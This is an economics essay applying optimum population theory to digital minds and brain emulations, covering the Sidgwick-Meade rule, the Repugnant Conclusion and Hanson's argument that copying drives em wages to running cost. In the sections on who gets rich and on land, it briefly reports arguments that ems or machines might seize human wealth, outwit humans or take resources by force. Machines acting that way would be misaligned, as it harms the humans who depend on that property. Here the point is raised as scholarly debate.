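# Optimum population theory and digital minds

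## How economists define the best population size

Optimum population theory is the branch of welfare economics that studies how many people there should be, given the available resources and technology. Economists developed it for humans, whose numbers change over generations, but the question becomes more pressing when another mind costs little to make. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and has interests that may matter morally. An em, short for brain emulation, is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson predicts that if anyone could copy ems freely, their wages would fall to the cost of running them. To judge whether such a world would hold too many minds, economists can use a precise rule that dates from the 1950s, though they disagree about the ethical assumptions that go into it.

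### Sidgwick's standard and Meade's addition

The classical standard is the total view, on which the best population is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick set it out in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that if extra people would be happy on the whole, we should weigh their happiness against the happiness that everyone else loses. So population should keep growing after average happiness has started to fall, and should stop only when the loss to everyone else equals the happiness of the next person added.

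Sidgwick's comparison leaves out the fact that a newcomer produces something as well as taking a share of what there is. James Meade, a British economist, added this to the theory in *Trade and Welfare* (1955). The book is mainly about controls on trade and on movements of labour and capital, and Atkinson and Weale (2000) count its contribution to optimum population theory among the original parts of that analysis. Meade also considered judging a population by its welfare per head but, according to Pitchford (1989), abandoned that standard in favour of total utility. The weakness of a per-head standard is that, in a world of fixed resources, welfare per head is highest when a handful of people have everything to themselves.

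### The Sidgwick-Meade rule

Suppose everyone is alike and everyone gets an equal share. Let N be the population, K the stock of resources and F(K,N) total output, so that each person consumes c = F(K,N)/N. Let U(c) be the welfare of a person who consumes c. On the total view, the task is to choose N to make this as large as possible:

N · U(F(K,N)/N)

Now add one person. Output rises by the newcomer's marginal product, F_N, which is the extra output that one more worker adds. The newcomer consumes c like everybody else, so the others must between them give up c − F_N. Each unit they give up costs them U′(c), the welfare a person gets from a little more consumption. Against that loss stands the newcomer's own welfare, U(c). Differentiating the total with respect to N gives the same balance:

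U(c) + U′(c) · (F_N − c)

At the best population this equals zero, and so

U(c) = U′(c) · (c − F_N)

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, who wrote about the problem in "On the Concept of Optimum Population" (1969), calls this the Sidgwick-Meade rule. If the left side is larger, the world would be better with more people, and if the right side is larger, it already has too many. When newcomers produce at least as much as they consume, the right side is zero or negative, so any life with positive welfare is worth adding.

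Doubling every welfare score doesn't change the best population size under this rule, but moving the zero point does. Economists use "neutral level" to mean the consumption, z, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it, so U(z) = 0.

Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, calculated the optimum for the simplest case, in which total consumption is fixed and additional people therefore produce nothing. Atkinson took welfare to be U = ln(c/z), where c is consumption and z is a neutral level of $1.25 a day, the extreme-poverty line in the UN's Millennium Development Goals. U′(c)·c then equals 1 at every level of consumption, and the rule becomes ln(c/z) = 1. The best consumption is therefore e (about 2.72) times the neutral level, or $3.40 a day. Average world consumption was more than seven times that, so by this measure the world's population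 was well below the optimum.

If the newcomers also work, the optimum moves further in the same direction. For example, if output grows with the square root of population, the marginal product is half of consumption per head. The rule then becomes ln(c/z) = ½, so the best consumption falls to about $2.06 a day and the best population rises. Atkinson notes that if machines do the conventional work in the future, an extra person would contribute less and the best population would be smaller.

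Inequality also affects the best population size. If half the people sharing Atkinson's fixed total consume 1.5 times the average and the other half consume 0.5 times the average, average welfare falls. The best average consumption then rises from $3.40 to about $3.92, so the same resources should support fewer people. This result depends on the logarithmic welfare formula. Atkinson shows that with a quadratic formula, inequality raises the best population size.

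### Why the total view favours crowds

Dasgupta has long used a different formula, U = B − c^(−σ), in which B is a ceiling that welfare approaches but never reaches, and the positive number σ sets how quickly extra consumption stops helping. With total consumption fixed, the rule gives a best consumption per person of (1+σ)^(1/σ) times the neutral level. This multiple is 2 for σ = 1, about 1.73 for σ = 2, and about 1.27 for σ = 10. As σ shrinks towards zero, it approaches Atkinson's 2.72.

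The more sharply the welfare curve bends, the larger the best population is and the poorer each person in it is. With a sharply bent curve, nearly all the benefit of consumption comes from the first stretch above the neutral level. Beyond that, further consumption adds little to a person's welfare, and the same goods would do more good if they supported an additional person through that first stretch. In Dasgupta's *Birth and Death*, which later became the main essay of the book *Time and the Generations* (2019), the best living standard approaches Sidgwick's "hedonistic zero" as the curve bends more and more sharply.

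"Poorer" here means having lower consumption, which need not mean lower welfare. At the optimum in Dasgupta's formula, each person has a fraction σ/(1+σ) of the greatest welfare that consumption could give, which is half when σ is 1 and two-thirds when σ is 2. As σ rises, optimal consumption falls towards the neutral level, while welfare rises as a share of its maximum. The same lives can therefore be accurately described as barely above neutral in consumption or as most of the way to the best available in welfare.

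Caring about equality makes the best population even larger, at least where everyone is alike. Atkinson reports this result from Dasgupta's work. It comes from adding up a concave function of people's welfare, which gives more weight to gains for the badly off, instead of adding up welfare itself. Dasgupta has known the result for years and still finds it puzzling.

Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, doubts the two usual reasons for assuming that the curve relating a person's welfare to consumption bends much. Aversion to inequality concerns how to add up different people's welfare, so it cannot determine how one person's welfare depends on consumption. Aversion to risk seems irrelevant because the problem involves no risk. Welfare probably does rise more and more slowly as consumption grows, but σ then has to come from evidence about how well people's lives go.

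The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people, all living extremely well, there is some much larger possible population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*). Parfit, a philosopher, named this the Repugnant Conclusion and took it as a reason to reject the total view.

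The economists' problem is narrower than Parfit's because they account for the resources extra people need. Parfit's argument can proceed by repeatedly doubling the population while leaving each person more than half as happy as before. Atkinson points out that this fails when a fixed total is shared and the welfare formula reaches zero at some positive level of consumption, because repeatedly halving each person's share eventually pushes people below that neutral level. Under the total view, the best population size therefore leaves each person with a multiple of neutral consumption, such as 2.72 or 1.73 depending on the formula, which may still be uncomfortably low.

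Dasgupta's main reply to Parfit is that the conclusion seems repugnant because we picture the wrong lives. If we have set the zero correctly, a life above it is good for the person living it, and we should accept that. Maskin calls this logic unassailable. Dasgupta warns against setting the zero by looking for people who barely prefer living to suicide, because fear of dying, religion and loyalty to family keep even deeply miserable people alive. He thinks a better test is to imagine creating a person and ask whether the life they would have should make us hesitate. Dasgupta thinks this test puts the zero well above a dollar or two a day, possibly far above.

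Cowie (2016), in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, accepts the test for the sake of argument but denies that it delivers this result. Billions of people live on less than $3 a day and have children. Thinking only of the child's welfare, one outsider could reasonably judge that it was fine to create those lives, which are ordinary by historical standards, and another could reasonably judge that it was not. This seems right, and it leaves the theory incomplete, because in the fixed-total case the best population varies inversely with the neutral level. If the neutral level is $3 instead of $1.25, Atkinson's optimum rises to $8.15 a day, with fewer than half as many people. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets the zero at a different point, a whole life spent in a coma.

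### Other ways to rank populations

When the number of people is fixed, maximising total welfare is the same as maximising average welfare. The two goals can conflict when a person is added. In *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) give the simplest case, in which the new person has a good but below-average life and affects nobody else. Total welfare rises, average welfare falls, and the welfare of those who would exist either way stays the same.

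On the average view, the best population is the one with the highest welfare per head. Dasgupta dismisses this view because, if each extra worker always adds less than the one before, the best number of people is zero. Maskin thinks the view is worth reconsidering, since a growing population can specialise, as Adam Smith described, and output per head may rise for a while before resources run short. The average view then picks the size at which a newcomer produces exactly what they consume (c = F_N), while the total view favours a much larger population. A worse problem for the average view than favouring small populations is that it can prefer adding a miserable person to adding people with good lives. Suppose 100 people have welfare 10. Adding 100 people with good lives at welfare 5 lowers the average to 7.5, while adding one person in misery at −5 lowers it only to about 9.9, so the average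 view favours adding the miserable person. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves, in *Population axiology*, treats it as at least as serious as Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

The critical-level view still totals welfare across people, but it holds that a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level α above zero. The best population maximises N·(U(c) − α), and in Atkinson's example the best consumption becomes e^α times $3.40. (Atkinson prints the multiple as 1 + α, which is close only when α is small.) The world of Atkinson's day would count as full only if the critical life were one lived on roughly $9 a day or more. One objection is that a life with welfare between zero and α is good for the person who has it but still counts against the world, so adding enough such lives can be worse than adding a few lives of misery. Greaves points out that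 raising α makes more good lives count against the world, while lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Maskin sees a limited place for the view in how parents think, since they want a child's life to be really good and not just better than nothing.

Many people would object to the premise of all this, because they think we have reason to benefit people who exist but no reason to create happy people. On this person-affecting view, a couple who decide against having a child do no wrong, however happy the child would have been. Broome shares the intuition but shows how hard it is to build a theory on it. Suppose the couple could have no child, a child with welfare 1, or the same child with welfare 2. If creating the child is neutral, having no child is exactly as good as each of the other options, so those two must be equally good. But the option with welfare 2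 is clearly better. Kuruc and colleagues make the general point that if a ranking covers every pair of outcomes, is consistent, and ranks an outcome higher when it is better for the same people, it must count an extra life above some level of welfare as an improvement. One can avoid this conclusion by refusing to compare populations of different people, but then, as Greaves notes, a future of blissful people is no better than a future of different people in hell.

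Dasgupta's own answer is to give up the search for a single ranking that holds from every point of view. Non-existence is not a state that anyone can be in, Dasgupta (1988) argued in *Lives and well-being*, so we should not expect one ethical ordering of outcomes when the number of future people is itself up for choice. What replaces it is the generation-relative view, on which those now alive may give less weight to people who do not yet exist. Suppose N₀ people exist and must choose how many others, N₁, to create, knowing that everyone will share equally. They maximise

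N₀ · U(c) + μ · N₁ · U(c)

where c is output per head for all N₀ + N₁ people and μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newcomers. Working through the same steps as before turns the Sidgwick-Meade rule into

U(c) = U′(c) · (c − F_N) · (N₀ + μN₁) / (μN₀ + μN₁)

When μ = 1, the last factor is 1 and the result is the same as on the total view. When μ is smaller, the factor exceeds 1, and newcomers must have better lives to justify adding them. For example, with Atkinson's fixed total and logarithm, if those now alive each start with ten times the neutral level, then on the total view the population should grow to about 3.7 times its present size, leaving each person with 2.7 times the neutral level. If those now alive give newcomers half weight, the population should grow to only about 2.4 times its present size, leaving each person with 4.1 times the neutral level.

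The answer now depends on how many people already exist. Dasgupta replies that this would be a defect in an ethical theory only if somebody had to judge the outcomes from no particular standpoint, and nobody does. Maskin accepts this but asks why a person should favour a whole generation and not only themselves. In Maskin's alternative, a single chooser has weight 1 and everyone else, existing or not, has some lower weight. Maskin does not recommend this change, and with good reason, since one chooser's extra weight is negligible among millions of people and the formula becomes practically the same as the total view. If families decide separately, each favouring its own children, they give less weight to the burdens they impose on others, and the population ends up larger than in Dasgupta's version. Maskin also objects that Dasgupta has each generation treat later generations' choices as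 fixed, when a change in today's population size would probably change those choices.

All of these standards have problems. Greaves surveys theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several conditions that each look compelling, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson argue that the average view also has repugnant implications, and that a theory should not be required to avoid such implications.

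### How many people, then?

In *Time and the Generations*, Dasgupta estimates the best population size under the generation-relative view. Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?* reports his range as 0.5 to 5 billion people. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much the biosphere can supply, how heavily to discount the welfare of future people, and how to weigh population size against living standards.

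In the same book, Partha and Aisha Dasgupta make a rougher but simpler calculation. World output was about $110 trillion a year, and humanity's ecological footprint was 60 per cent above the sustainable level, so perhaps $70 trillion a year could be sustained. In rich countries, reported happiness no longer rises with income above $20,000 a head. At that income, the earth can sustain 3.5 billion people, and at $10,000 it can sustain 7 billion. The result depends mostly on the living standard chosen. If we ignore differences in how the dollars are measured, the same $70 trillion would support over 50 billion people at Atkinson's $3.40 a day.

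These estimates treat people as consumers of a fixed supply. *Marginal Benefits of Population* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) adds that people also have ideas, which everyone can use at once. In their model, a larger population leaves each person a smaller share of natural resources but maintains a larger stock of knowledge. When the population grows by 1 per cent, long-run income per head changes by the percentage gain in productivity from the added people's ideas minus the share of world income that goes to natural resources. Eden and Kuruc put the gain at 0.2 to 0.6 and the share at 0.02 to 0.1. In terms of the Sidgwick-Meade rule, the newcomer produces more than they consume, and at present numbers both the total and the average view favour more people.

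Without the effect of ideas, a small resource share implies the outcome Parfit feared, a large population whose lives are barely worth living. If natural resources earn 5 per cent of income at every population size, c − F_N is only 5 per cent of consumption. With Atkinson's logarithmic utility function, the best population under the total view is then the one at which consumption is about 5 per cent above the neutral level.

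Atkinson cites a review that found inconsistent evidence for such scale effects in the production of ideas, and adds that inventors build on one another's work, so a larger population may just go further down a dead end. The more serious dispute is over the price of nature. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, uses natural resources' share of income to estimate that 1 per cent fewer people would raise income per head by only 0.05 per cent by leaving more resources for each person. But that share measures what resource owners earn, and Dasgupta objects that much of the biosphere has no owner and no price. Eden and Kuruc also assume that humanity already limits itself to what nature can regenerate, which the Dasguptas' footprint figure contradicts. Kuruc's claim covers populations near or below today's, since it is hard to know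 which resources would become scarce at much larger ones.

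## Why cheap copying pushes wages down to running cost

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. If wages rise above what a family needs to live on, more children survive and grow up to work the same land. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest, so wages fall until the population stops growing. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) describes most of history before the Industrial Revolution this way. After that, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose.

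Humans escaped subsistence wages partly because they reproduce slowly. A child takes some twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copied em could start work at once. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that the em population could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers for it, provided somebody paid for them. The equivalent of subsistence for an em is its running cost, the resources needed to keep it operating.

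Hanson gives the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for more people like her, but she would agree to be copied if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can borrow the money to buy its computer, so its wage has to cover the loan repayments and some minimum standard of living. Making another copy is profitable as long as contract lawyers earn more than that, so copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest income any such lawyer will accept. Even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few who agreed could fill the whole profession.

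How low the wage then falls depends on who gets copied. Few people who would make productive ems would work for bare subsistence today. But lenders would look for the capable people willing to work for the least, and copies inherit their original's values exactly, so copies of people who value life even when it is hard would soon make up most of the population. Hanson does not expect these ems to become as poor as possible, because some leisure keeps workers productive enough to cover its cost, and competition would remove only the comforts that cost more than they add to output.

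Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, developed this into a detailed picture of an em economy. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said a wage must cover the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get a second productive em to compete for the job. Training becomes cheap per worker because a million copies can share the cost of one education. The extra payment matters because an em with a unique skill could limit its own copying to keep its price up. Hanson's argument therefore requires enough competitors, which he expects once scientists have scanned about 1,000 humans and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Almost all wages would then be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

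The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* asks whether Hanson means wages 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. In a reply under the review, a commenter who is evidently Hanson, since he regrets not having been clearer, guesses that wages are typically 10 per cent above subsistence but vary between individuals.

### The model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) puts the argument into a standard growth model. Output is

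Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson's main change is to write labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace humans. Ems would count, and so would any other sufficiently capable AI.

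Investors tie wages to the price of computers. Somebody who buys a computer at price P gives up interest on the money, at rate I, and also loses value as computers get cheaper, at rate d. The computer has to earn enough to cover both:

Y_M = (I + d) · P

Investors can spend the same money on a machine worker, so once they are buying both, the two must earn the same. The wage, Y_L, therefore also equals (I + d) · P. Suppose interest is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.35. A computer that costs $1,000 must then earn about $450 a year. Two years later the same model costs $500, and the worker it runs earns about $225 a year. A human competing with that worker earns no more for the same work.

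None of this affects humans while computers are expensive. As long as human labour costs less than the hardware that could replace it, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Growth in both periods follows one formula:

g_Y = (g_A + a · g_H + m · d) / (1 − β − m)

Here g_Y, g_A and g_H are the growth rates of output, technology and the human population. The exponent a applies to work that only humans do, and m to work that computers can do. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumes that technology grows by 1 per cent a year and the human population by 1.5 per cent. The wage column below follows from his equations.

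| Case | a | m | Output growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years | rise about 3% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months | halve every two years |
| Some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months | rise about 30% a year |

Growth jumps because cheaper computers lower the cost of nearly all labour, and because investors can add workers the way they add machines. The third case arises if, for example, customers pay for the status of being served by a human. Human wages then rise with world output, while the machines' wages keep falling with the price of computers.

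Hanson's numbers also imply how fast the population grows. The wage is αY/L, so the number of workers grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate at which wages fall. That is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 a year, which multiplies the population by about 2.2 annually. After ten years, output is about 90 times as large, the number of workers is about 2,900 times as large, and output per worker is about 1/32 of what it was.

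In the model, a machine worker's wage always equals the rent on its own computer, so its wage and running costs fall at the same rate. The worker can buy less and less of anything whose price isn't falling, such as land. The Bayesian Investor review suggests that calling ems rich people with high living expenses is just as plausible as calling them poor. Wages stop falling when computers stop getting cheaper.

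In a fuller version of the model, humans have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others, and machines take over the jobs one by one. Human wages can rise for a long time first, because machines doing some jobs make the remaining human jobs more valuable. The takeover can still be quick, and in one example machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

Hanson supported these growth rates with a projection from economic history. Its median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years was around 2025. That hasn't happened, but machines that can do every job more cheaply than humans haven't arrived either, so the failed projection is evidence against the date but little evidence about the mechanism. His assumption about prices now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* pages report that the cost of a given level of AI performance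 has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though this was measured on mathematics, science and game benchmarks, which are quite different from jobs.

Hanson's expectation about the order in which the technologies would arrive has held up less well. *The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. AI has advanced much faster, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. This matters little for the wage prediction and may even strengthen it, since a designed worker need not demand more than its running cost.

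### Who gets rich

In the second row of the table, human wages collapse while output grows by 45 per cent a year. The gains go to whoever owns the computers, land and firms. If humans keep a constant share of these, their income grows by 45 per cent a year while their population grows by 1.5 per cent, so they can get richer without working. Hanson had made the same point in 1994, adding that humans could also own the firms that lend to ems and collect a large part of em wages as loan repayments.

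The economist Bryan Caplan, a friend and critic of Hanson's, agrees with him on this point. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he sums up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Simon is Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. The argument applies to humans as a group, but anyone who owns nothing except their ability to work would depend on charity or public support. Hanson warned that many people might fail to buy other assets in time.

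Caplan doubts that humans would keep their property. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, he notes that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of a seizure in any human year would be about 40 per cent. This assumes roughly a hundred generations a year, each with the same independent risk, but a legal order that has lasted ninety generations is probably safer than a new one. Hanson argues that ems would rely on the same courts and financial system as humans, so robbing humans would put the ems' own savings at risk. Caplan also expects employers to select ems for docility, which would make revolt unlikely.

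### What could keep wages up

Caplan criticizes the growth rate most sharply. *The Age of Em* estimates that the economy would double every month, partly because today's manufacturing equipment could perhaps copy itself in weeks or months. Caplan replies that zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and that humans, working at human speed, would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

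This seems right about monthly doubling, but it does little to keep wages above running cost. Malthus's mechanism requires workers to multiply faster than output, and bottlenecks in output make that easier. A shortage of computers would instead keep ems expensive to run, which would protect human wages for a while. The ems themselves would gain nothing, because hardware rents would rise to absorb whatever they earned.

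Governments could limit copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson thinks a worldwide limit on copying would work but would need very strong surveillance. A country that acted alone would lose business to its neighbours, and the higher its minimum wage, the more an employer would gain by running hidden copies. He may be overrating evasion, because enough hidden ems to move the wages of a whole profession would need a lot of hardware and electricity, which are harder to conceal than one copy. Competition between countries is the more serious obstacle, since ems in virtual offices could work from almost anywhere.

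Even without regulation, wages fall only under particular conditions, which Trammell and Korinek set out in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). Suppose that no natural resource is scarce and that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Machines that substitute perfectly for humans then affect wages as immigrants with the same mix of skills as the locals would, and wages recover once investment in equipment has caught up. If the machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise rapidly, because each human works alongside an enormous stock of machines.

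Wages can still fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that humans use. In a model based partly on Hanson's, human wages grow at the rate

g_A − α · g_θ

where g_A is now the growth of general productivity, g_θ is the growth in how much work a robot does per dollar of its cost, and α is the exponent on equipment. If α is a third and robots become twice as cost-effective every two years, general productivity must grow by almost 12 per cent a year to stop wages falling. If it grows by 1 per cent, wages fall by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 35 per cent in Hanson's model. The difference comes from the interest rate. Hanson holds it constant, while here it rises as robots improve, and dearer capital means that a robot has to earn more.

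Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches Hanson's conclusion by a different argument. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the work, which is what those resources could earn elsewhere.

### Land and energy

A scarce natural input brings back Malthus's original problem. Barnett's version adds land, W, to the production function:

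Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by s^(−c), where c is land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share at under 5 per cent. With c = 0.05, an economy with a thousand times as many workers and machines would pay wages 29 per cent lower, and halving wages would take a millionfold expansion. Modest innovation could more than offset that decline for a long time. But the formula assumes that land's share stays constant, and if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share rises as they become abundant.

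Barnett argues that innovation must eventually slow. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could fall long before innovation slows if AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways. With a = 0.6, ten times as much labour and no extra capital would cut wages by 60 per cent. In a purely human economy, wages could not stay below what a human needs to live, because starvation would shrink the workforce until wages rose. Machines that use less energy than humans for the same work remove that floor. Barnett's rough guess is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Humans with other income could still live well.

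Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land is scarce and machines are imperfect substitutes for people. If technical progress improves only machines and land takes 5 per cent of income, human wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. An elasticity of 20 means that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 per cent more machines per worker. Many AI systems might be less substitutable for people than that, but a copied lawyer who competes with human lawyers probably would not be, so the prediction of falling wages is most secure in the case Hanson began with.

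Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines symmetrically, as two populations that absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink according to how much they absorb. Output is

Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed supply of land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Each human needs s_h to keep the human population steady, and each machine needs s_m. Start with as many humans as the land can support and no machines. A machine produces more than it absorbs, and so leaves something over for humans, only if

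(1 − α) · A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

If α is 0.05 and humans own the land, machines need to be only about 5 per cent more productive than humans, per unit of resources they absorb, to support more humans than the land could feed without machines. Each machine earns just what it needs to keep running, and humans collect all the rent. Korinek calls such machines "emancipated but broke".

The outcome changes if machines own land too. As their productivity grows, they can outbid humans for it, and both the human wage and the human population shrink towards zero. Korinek finds three exceptions: humans survive if they keep all the property, if machines have no use for the scarce inputs humans live on, or if machines need something that only human labour can produce. Hanson and Caplan are counting on the first exception. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several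 ways it could fail: machines might save more patiently than humans, outwit them, or take resources by force.

Machines would not need human customers either. A reader of Caplan's review asked what ems would produce so much of, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications.

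### How many digital minds?

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, among them philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. Respondents were then asked to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that, within five years of the first, digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. That could mean a billion minds, or far fewer with larger capacities. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely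 or important.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) counts individuals, and avoids the question of consciousness by using traits that an observer can check: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, learning, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits to count, but not all. One estimate adds up the likely demand for each use, from virtual friends to office workers. The other projects the supply of AI chips and the share that digital minds might use. Both range from millions to tens of billions. The abstract gives 2050 as the date by which hundreds of millions could exist, but the executive summary gives the early 2030s for that many, and possibly billions by 2050. The range is wide enough to include both forecasts, so neither date deserves much weight.

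Hardware could already support a large digital population. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The estimate covers running programs, whether or not any of them has a mind. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The worker population in Hanson's 2001 model doubles almost exactly as fast.

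Shiller nevertheless expects demand to limit the number of digital minds. In the median case, most are companions, personal secretaries and game characters, and their number depends on how many humans want them. Copied workers have no such limit, and the highest estimates come partly from scenarios in which AI replaces office workers on a large scale. At the growth rate implied by Hanson's model, 300 million workers would become 30 billion in under six years.

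## Whether free copying makes too many digital minds or too few

Free copying stops when the wage falls to running cost. Whether that is too early or too late depends on whether one more copy would be worth making. If the copy consumes exactly its marginal product, everyone else has as much as before, so by the Sidgwick-Meade rule it is worth making if its life is above the neutral level. The investor who pays for it considers instead whether its wage will cover its cost.

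The two tests give the same answer only if running cost equals the neutral level. If running cost is higher, copying stops while the last em still has a good life, and a subsidy could support more good lives. If it is lower, investors can profit from lives that are bad for the ems living them.

One more copy also lowers other ems' wages and raises the incomes of the owners of hardware and land. The owners gain what the other ems lose, but a unit of consumption matters more to a poor em than to a rich owner, so total welfare falls. Hanson argued in 1994 that falling wealth per copy isn't bad from the ems' point of view, since an em who copies herself prefers many poorer copies to one richer one. But that argument doesn't cover ems who refuse to be copied, such as a contract lawyer whose wage falls by the same amount.

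### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers that don't come from a published model. Output is K^0.3 · N^0.7, where N is the number of ems and K is all other inputs, held fixed. An em that consumes c has welfare ln(c/s), where s is the neutral level of consumption, at which welfare is zero. Running an em also costs s.

If the ems share all output equally, the rule becomes ln(c/s) = 0.3, so the best consumption is 1.35s. The population at that point is indexed to 100.

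Now suppose that ems live on wages alone, which make up 70 per cent of output, and that owners are so rich that extra income is worth almost nothing to them. An additional em has welfare ln(w/s) at wage w, but lowers the other ems' combined wages by 0.3w and their combined welfare by 0.3. The best wage is therefore 1.35s again, but only about 30 ems can earn that much. Under free copying, the wage falls to s, and there are 83 ems with a total welfare of zero.

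| Arrangement | Consumption per em | Number of ems | Total em welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing, best number | 1.35s | 100 | 30 |
| Wages only, best number | 1.35s | 30 | 9.1 |
| Free copying, running cost 0.8s | 0.8s | 174 | −39 |
| Free copying, running cost s | s | 83 | 0 |
| Free copying, running cost 1.2s | 1.2s | 45 | 8.2 |
| Free copying, running cost 1.5s | 1.5s | 21 | 8.7 |

So 83 ems are too many if they live on wages, but too few if they share all income equally. With equal shares, each of the 83 would consume 1.43s and their total welfare would be 29.5, almost the maximum. Most of the loss therefore comes from how income is distributed, not from the number of ems. But if every new copy were entitled to an equal share, people would have reason to keep copying until there were 272 ems, when the share would fall to s and total welfare would return to zero.

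If running cost is above 1.35s, free copying makes too few ems. At 1.5s, copying stops at 21 ems because the next one could not pay for its hardware, although its life would be good. If the owners gave up all their income, 70 ems could live at that standard. If running cost is below s, every em has a life worse than nothing, and each additional em that investors make worsens the result.

The answer also depends on how much owners' income matters. If a unit of income were worth as much to owners as to ems, owners' gains from wage cuts would offset ems' losses, and the best wage would be s. If owners consume ten times as much as ems and the same welfare formula applies to both, the best wage is 1.31s.

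With logarithmic welfare and running cost equal to the neutral level, free copying makes e (about 2.7) times the best number of wage-earning ems, whatever the exponent. If land is the only scarce input and takes 5 per cent of income, the exponent is 0.05 and the best wage is just 1.05s. Small differences in wages then go with large differences in the number of ems. Hanson has guessed that typical em wages would be 10 per cent above subsistence. That wage gives 60 ems, twice the best number, if the exponent is 0.3, but only about 40 per cent of the best number if it is 0.05.

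New ideas could eliminate the overshoot. If 1 per cent more ems raised productivity by more than 0.3 per cent, each copy would raise the other ems' wages, and there could not be too many. Eden and Kuruc's range for humans, 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, includes values above and below that threshold. Copies of a few people would probably have fewer distinct ideas than the same number of different people, and Hanson expected large families of copies to do worse in creative trades.

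Governments could try to correct an overshoot with a minimum wage. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes argued for labour laws that would give ems short hours and time of their own. Hanson replied that raising wages a lot would prevent the vast majority of ems from existing. He considers creating lives worth living a moral good, so he counts this against such a policy, though not decisively. Hughes agreed about the effect and compared it to that of schooling laws, which gave parents less reason to have children for their labour.

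The example partly supports each of them. Raising the wage from s to 1.35s cuts the number of ems by nearly two-thirds and raises total welfare from zero to the maximum that wages alone can provide. Raising the wage from s to 10s would leave fewer than one em in 2,000, and total welfare would be about 1 per cent of that maximum.

### Are lives at running cost worth living?

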